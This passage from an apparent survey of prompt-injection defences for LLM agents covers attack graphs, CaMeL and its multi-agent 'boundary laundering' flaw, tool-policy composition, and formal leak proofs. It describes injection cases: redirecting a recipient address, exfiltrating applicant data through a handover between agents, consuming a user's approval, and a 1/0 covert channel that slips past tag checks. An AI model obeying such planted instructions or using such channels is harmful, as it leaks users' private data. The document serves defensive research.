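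Jha and colleagues show that a program can check a proposed set of fixes in time proportional to the size of the graph. The program deletes every attack step that the fixes prevent, then tests whether the attacker can still reach the goal.

Finding the smallest set is much harder. Jha and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest group of items that includes at least one from every set in a collection. Here the items are attack steps, and each set contains the steps on one path.

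A faster, approximate method removes the step that appears on the most paths, then repeats this on the remaining paths until none are left. Suppose an agent has six paths. Three start with a web page and three with an email. Two of each kind end with the agent sending mail, one web path ends in a public post, and one email path ends in a payment. The middle steps are all different. The method first removes the ability to send mail, which cuts four paths, then needs one fix for each of the other two, making three fixes in total. Removing access to the web and the inbox would have cut all six paths with two fixes.

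The approximate answer is at most *H*(*d*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*d* times the size of the smallest set, where *d* is the largest number of paths that share a step. This guarantee is loose for big graphs, since *H*(*d*) is about 7.5 when *d* is 1,000 and about 14.4 when *d* is a million.

The smallest set may also be a bad choice. An assistant that can't read web pages or email may be useless, so its owner might prefer the three fixes.

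### A graph's predictions against two teams of attackers

All these methods assume that the graph contains the paths attackers will use. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested this assumption for MulVAL in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, and knew of no earlier test of an attack graph tool against observed attacks.

Sommestad and Sandström tested MulVAL on 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. Scripts imitating office workers opened every attachment and clicked every link. Two teams of security specialists, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, attacked the machines for 48 hours in November 2012, using only publicly available tools and exploits. The researchers gave MulVAL the network's configuration and the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner, then compared its predictions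 with the teams' logs.

The attackers gained full control of 40 machines:

| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Attackers succeeded | Attackers did not succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

A defender who had picked 80 machines at random would have expected to include about 16 of the 40. MulVAL's 80 included six.

MulVAL missed these 34 machines partly because the scanner had not found the vulnerability that the attackers used on each one. But when Sommestad and Sandström added the missing vulnerabilities by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more. For the other 27, it predicted that the attacker would get some access but not full control, because it treated a remote exploit as giving only an ordinary user's rights. With this also corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40.

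Under a more cautious reading, a machine is at risk if the attacker could get any access at all. With the missing vulnerabilities added, this reading also catches all 40, but it flags the vast majority of the other machines too, so it hardly helps a defender choose among them.

The 34 machines that MulVAL missed are stronger evidence against it than the 74 it flagged that nobody took over. The attackers may have run out of time or missed a real path to those 74, but an analysis that is supposed to include every possible attack should never classify a successful one as impossible. Still, this was one exercise with one tool and one scanner, on networks with unusually old software, and Sommestad and Sandström recommend caution and further tests.

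Sommestad and Sandström also didn't test a ranking. MulVAL produced 495,360 unranked paths, and they expected that defenders would need another method to make sense of the results.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test for agents. *ATAG* doesn't compare its ranking with the results of attacks. The closest evidence is the SkillReact audit, which checked whether flagged pairs of skills were real, but not whether attackers would succeed more often with the highest-ranked pairs. A proper test would fix the ranking in advance, have independent attackers target the agents, and record every successful attack, including any that used paths missing from the graph.

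*ATAG* may well produce similar errors. Its database of model weaknesses serves the same purpose as the vulnerability scanner but covers far less of its field. Its rule that any input filter stops an injection is at least as crude as MulVAL's assumption about remote exploits.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from untrusted text

Blocking a step that all the paths need makes sense if nobody can predict which path an attacker will take. In an injection-to-action chain, the planted text has to influence a tool call. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is designed to stop untrusted text from choosing the calls and to limit how it can affect the values passed to them.

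Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program with the tool calls the task needs. It never sees untrusted content.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables.
3. If the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
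4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against a policy.

The split between two models comes from a design that Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL adds the program and the tags.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. The program reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the message. A planted instruction can't add another tool call, but it might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that requires the recipient to come from a trusted source would prevent this, but it would also block the legitimate task, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted channel.

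### Secure agents, insecure system

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with several agents working together. In its demonstration, an orchestrator gets information about job applicants from a database agent, summarises it, and has a notification agent send the summary to a colleague. Each agent runs CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database has no effect on the first two agents' programs. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore reads the planted instruction and adds an email sending the data to an outsider.

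Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that some request can cause it in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each request one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model.

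They tested both versions on a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, with 949 injected tasks per model and setup. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
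| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers had turned off all policies on data, so the separation alone produced these results. GPT-5.5's score suggests that the attacks were too weak to challenge the newest models, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4.1's result is more informative because CaMeL protected a model that was otherwise easy to attack.

The protection made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. This is partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it receives any tool results, so it can't adapt when a tool returns something unexpected.

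### One policy for a chain of tools

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around a program. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) propose a method that treats the agent as an unpredictable caller and controls only its tools.

Each tool has a policy that records, among other things, the most sensitive data it handles, whether it can send data out, and the parts of the network where it may run. When a session starts, the software combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested and keeps the strictest value of each setting. If *C*ᵢ is the sensitivity level of tool *i* and *Z*ᵢ is its set of permitted network zones, the session gets

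*C* = max(*C*₀, *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ) and *Z* = *Z*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Z*ₙ,

where *C*₀ is the sensitivity of the input data. The software rejects the session if *Z* is empty, or if *C* is "confidential" or higher and any tool can send data out. Adding a tool can therefore only make the combined policy stricter.

Checking pairs of tools isn't enough. If three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

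A second check runs during the session. In one of the team's examples, an agent reads public documents and then looks up confidential salaries. The lookup succeeds, but when the agent later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the software blocks the upload and ends the session.

Schneider and colleagues applied the first check to a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 different policies. In the default mode, where every tool must have clearance for the session's most sensitive data, the check blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. A mode without that requirement blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. The team didn't run attacks or tasks against the first check, so these figures don't measure how often attacks succeed or how many useful tasks the agent could still complete. They demonstrated the second check only with three scenarios.

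The catalogue gives some idea of how much the checks restrict agents. In either mode, a coding agent couldn't have both its file-reading and web-search tools in one session. The email tool was incompatible with every tool that had a different policy. Schneider and colleagues argue that wrongly blocking a task is better than leaking data, because an organisation can notice the blocked task and correct the policy, but can't take back the data. That's fair, but developers who can't do ordinary work will probably ask for looser policies or turn the checks off.

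The labels also record how secret data is, but not whether a stranger wrote it. The checks on outgoing data wouldn't stop an agent from following an injected instruction to delete files inside the company.

### What the machine-checked proofs establish

A benchmark can't show that no attack will ever succeed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives definitions and proofs for this purpose, and the proof checker Isabelle has verified them.

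A traditional definition of security requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's private data. This is too strict for many agents. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests from strangers must reveal when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same program under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text.

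Two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ leak a difference between the user's secrets in those runs if

Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂),

where Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. An agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent could also leak every difference that the agent leaks, perhaps in response to another message. By this definition, an injection that gets the calendar assistant to reveal its user's free hours isn't a leak, since an honest meeting request would have revealed them too. An injection that gets it to include a password reset code is.

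The main result, the fence theorem, concerns a monitor that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently removes every tool an injection could call. With this monitor, every program is relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

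The program has to lock any tool that can send data before it reads untrusted text. If it reads an email, then a secret, and then locks the sending tool, a call injected by the email can send the secret before the tool is locked. If it locks the tool between the two reads, an injected call can still send any private data the agent already had in memory.

Dongol's examples also show a problem with asking users for approval. If a user approves the agent's next email without specifying its contents, an injected call can use up that approval to send private data, and the monitor will then block the real reply. Approving the exact email prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn something.

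Of 25 small example agents, ten are secure, nine leak, and six are secure only under certain conditions. Some of the "secure" verdicts cover only the particular attack in the example. One agent with CaMeL-style tags is secure whatever its quarantined model does, but only because the monitor blocks the honest reply too. Another tagged agent leaks by sending 1 or 0 depending on the user's private notes. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the tag check, but the choice between them reveals something about the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which CaMeL fails to tag a value because the program didn't take a certain branch. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close this kind of gap, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

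The proofs cover only leaks, so they don't apply to an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. They also exclude systems with several agents and any agent whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, as ordinary agents do, including the one in the GitHub exploit. A monitor that blocks every call would count as secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

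### Policies need a map, and a map needs enforcement

Someone has to write a monitor's policies, and strict policies block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 without injections. CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, both blocked 17 of the tasks, and the two systems disagreed on another 16. A further 22 failed under both because the model's program didn't do what the user had asked.

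Policies are hard to write for some tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the effect of a mouse click depends on what is on the screen. An agent also can't plan every step in advance if the steps are in the document it has been asked to follow.

A graph can help by showing where a policy is missing. In the job-applicant example, each agent's protection worked as designed, and the gap was in the handover between them. A graph with edges for these handovers would show a defender the route from the database to the notification agent, even without a ranking. Graphs like BloodHound's can also reveal access that no policy covers because nobody knew the agent had it.

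An attack graph doesn't block unsafe calls, and it goes out of date when an MCP server adds a tool. A monitor that denies unknown tools by default would still block the new one. But policies go out of date too. Schneider and colleagues expect organisations to revise them throughout a tool's life. They warn that tool developers have an incentive to make policies permissive, and they want a central security team to set minimum requirements.

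A wrong trust label can also make both graphs and monitors fail. If someone labels a mail reader as a source of trusted text, the graph will omit the attack path that starts there, and a monitor like Dongol's won't take away any tools when the agent reads the mail.

Several researchers treat analysis and enforcement as complements. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) bases its recommended controls on its analysis of an attack chain and cites CaMeL as one way to enforce them. It also recommends treating any change to the system as a new release that needs a security review. In 2002, Jha and colleagues similarly proposed using attack graphs to decide where to put intrusion detectors and to match their alerts to the steps of a known path.

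CaMeLoT comes closest to combining path analysis with blocking unsafe calls. Before an agent's program runs, CaMeLoT uses a model checker, the kind of tool that produced the early attack graphs, to look for a sequence of steps that would break a policy. If it finds one, it returns the sequence to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. This method can check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that Nikolaou and colleagues examined. The other six depend on facts that aren't available until the program runs, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them at runtime. CaMeLoT also examines only one program at a time and doesn't list or rank the paths through a whole system.

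The published evidence favours blocking unsafe calls as a defender's first step, at least for agents that can work from a fixed program. CaMeL has reduced measured attack success rates, while nobody has shown that fixing the top-ranked paths does the same for agents. Where a monitor would block too much of an agent's work, a defender still has to choose which permissions to remove first, with only untested rankings as a guide.
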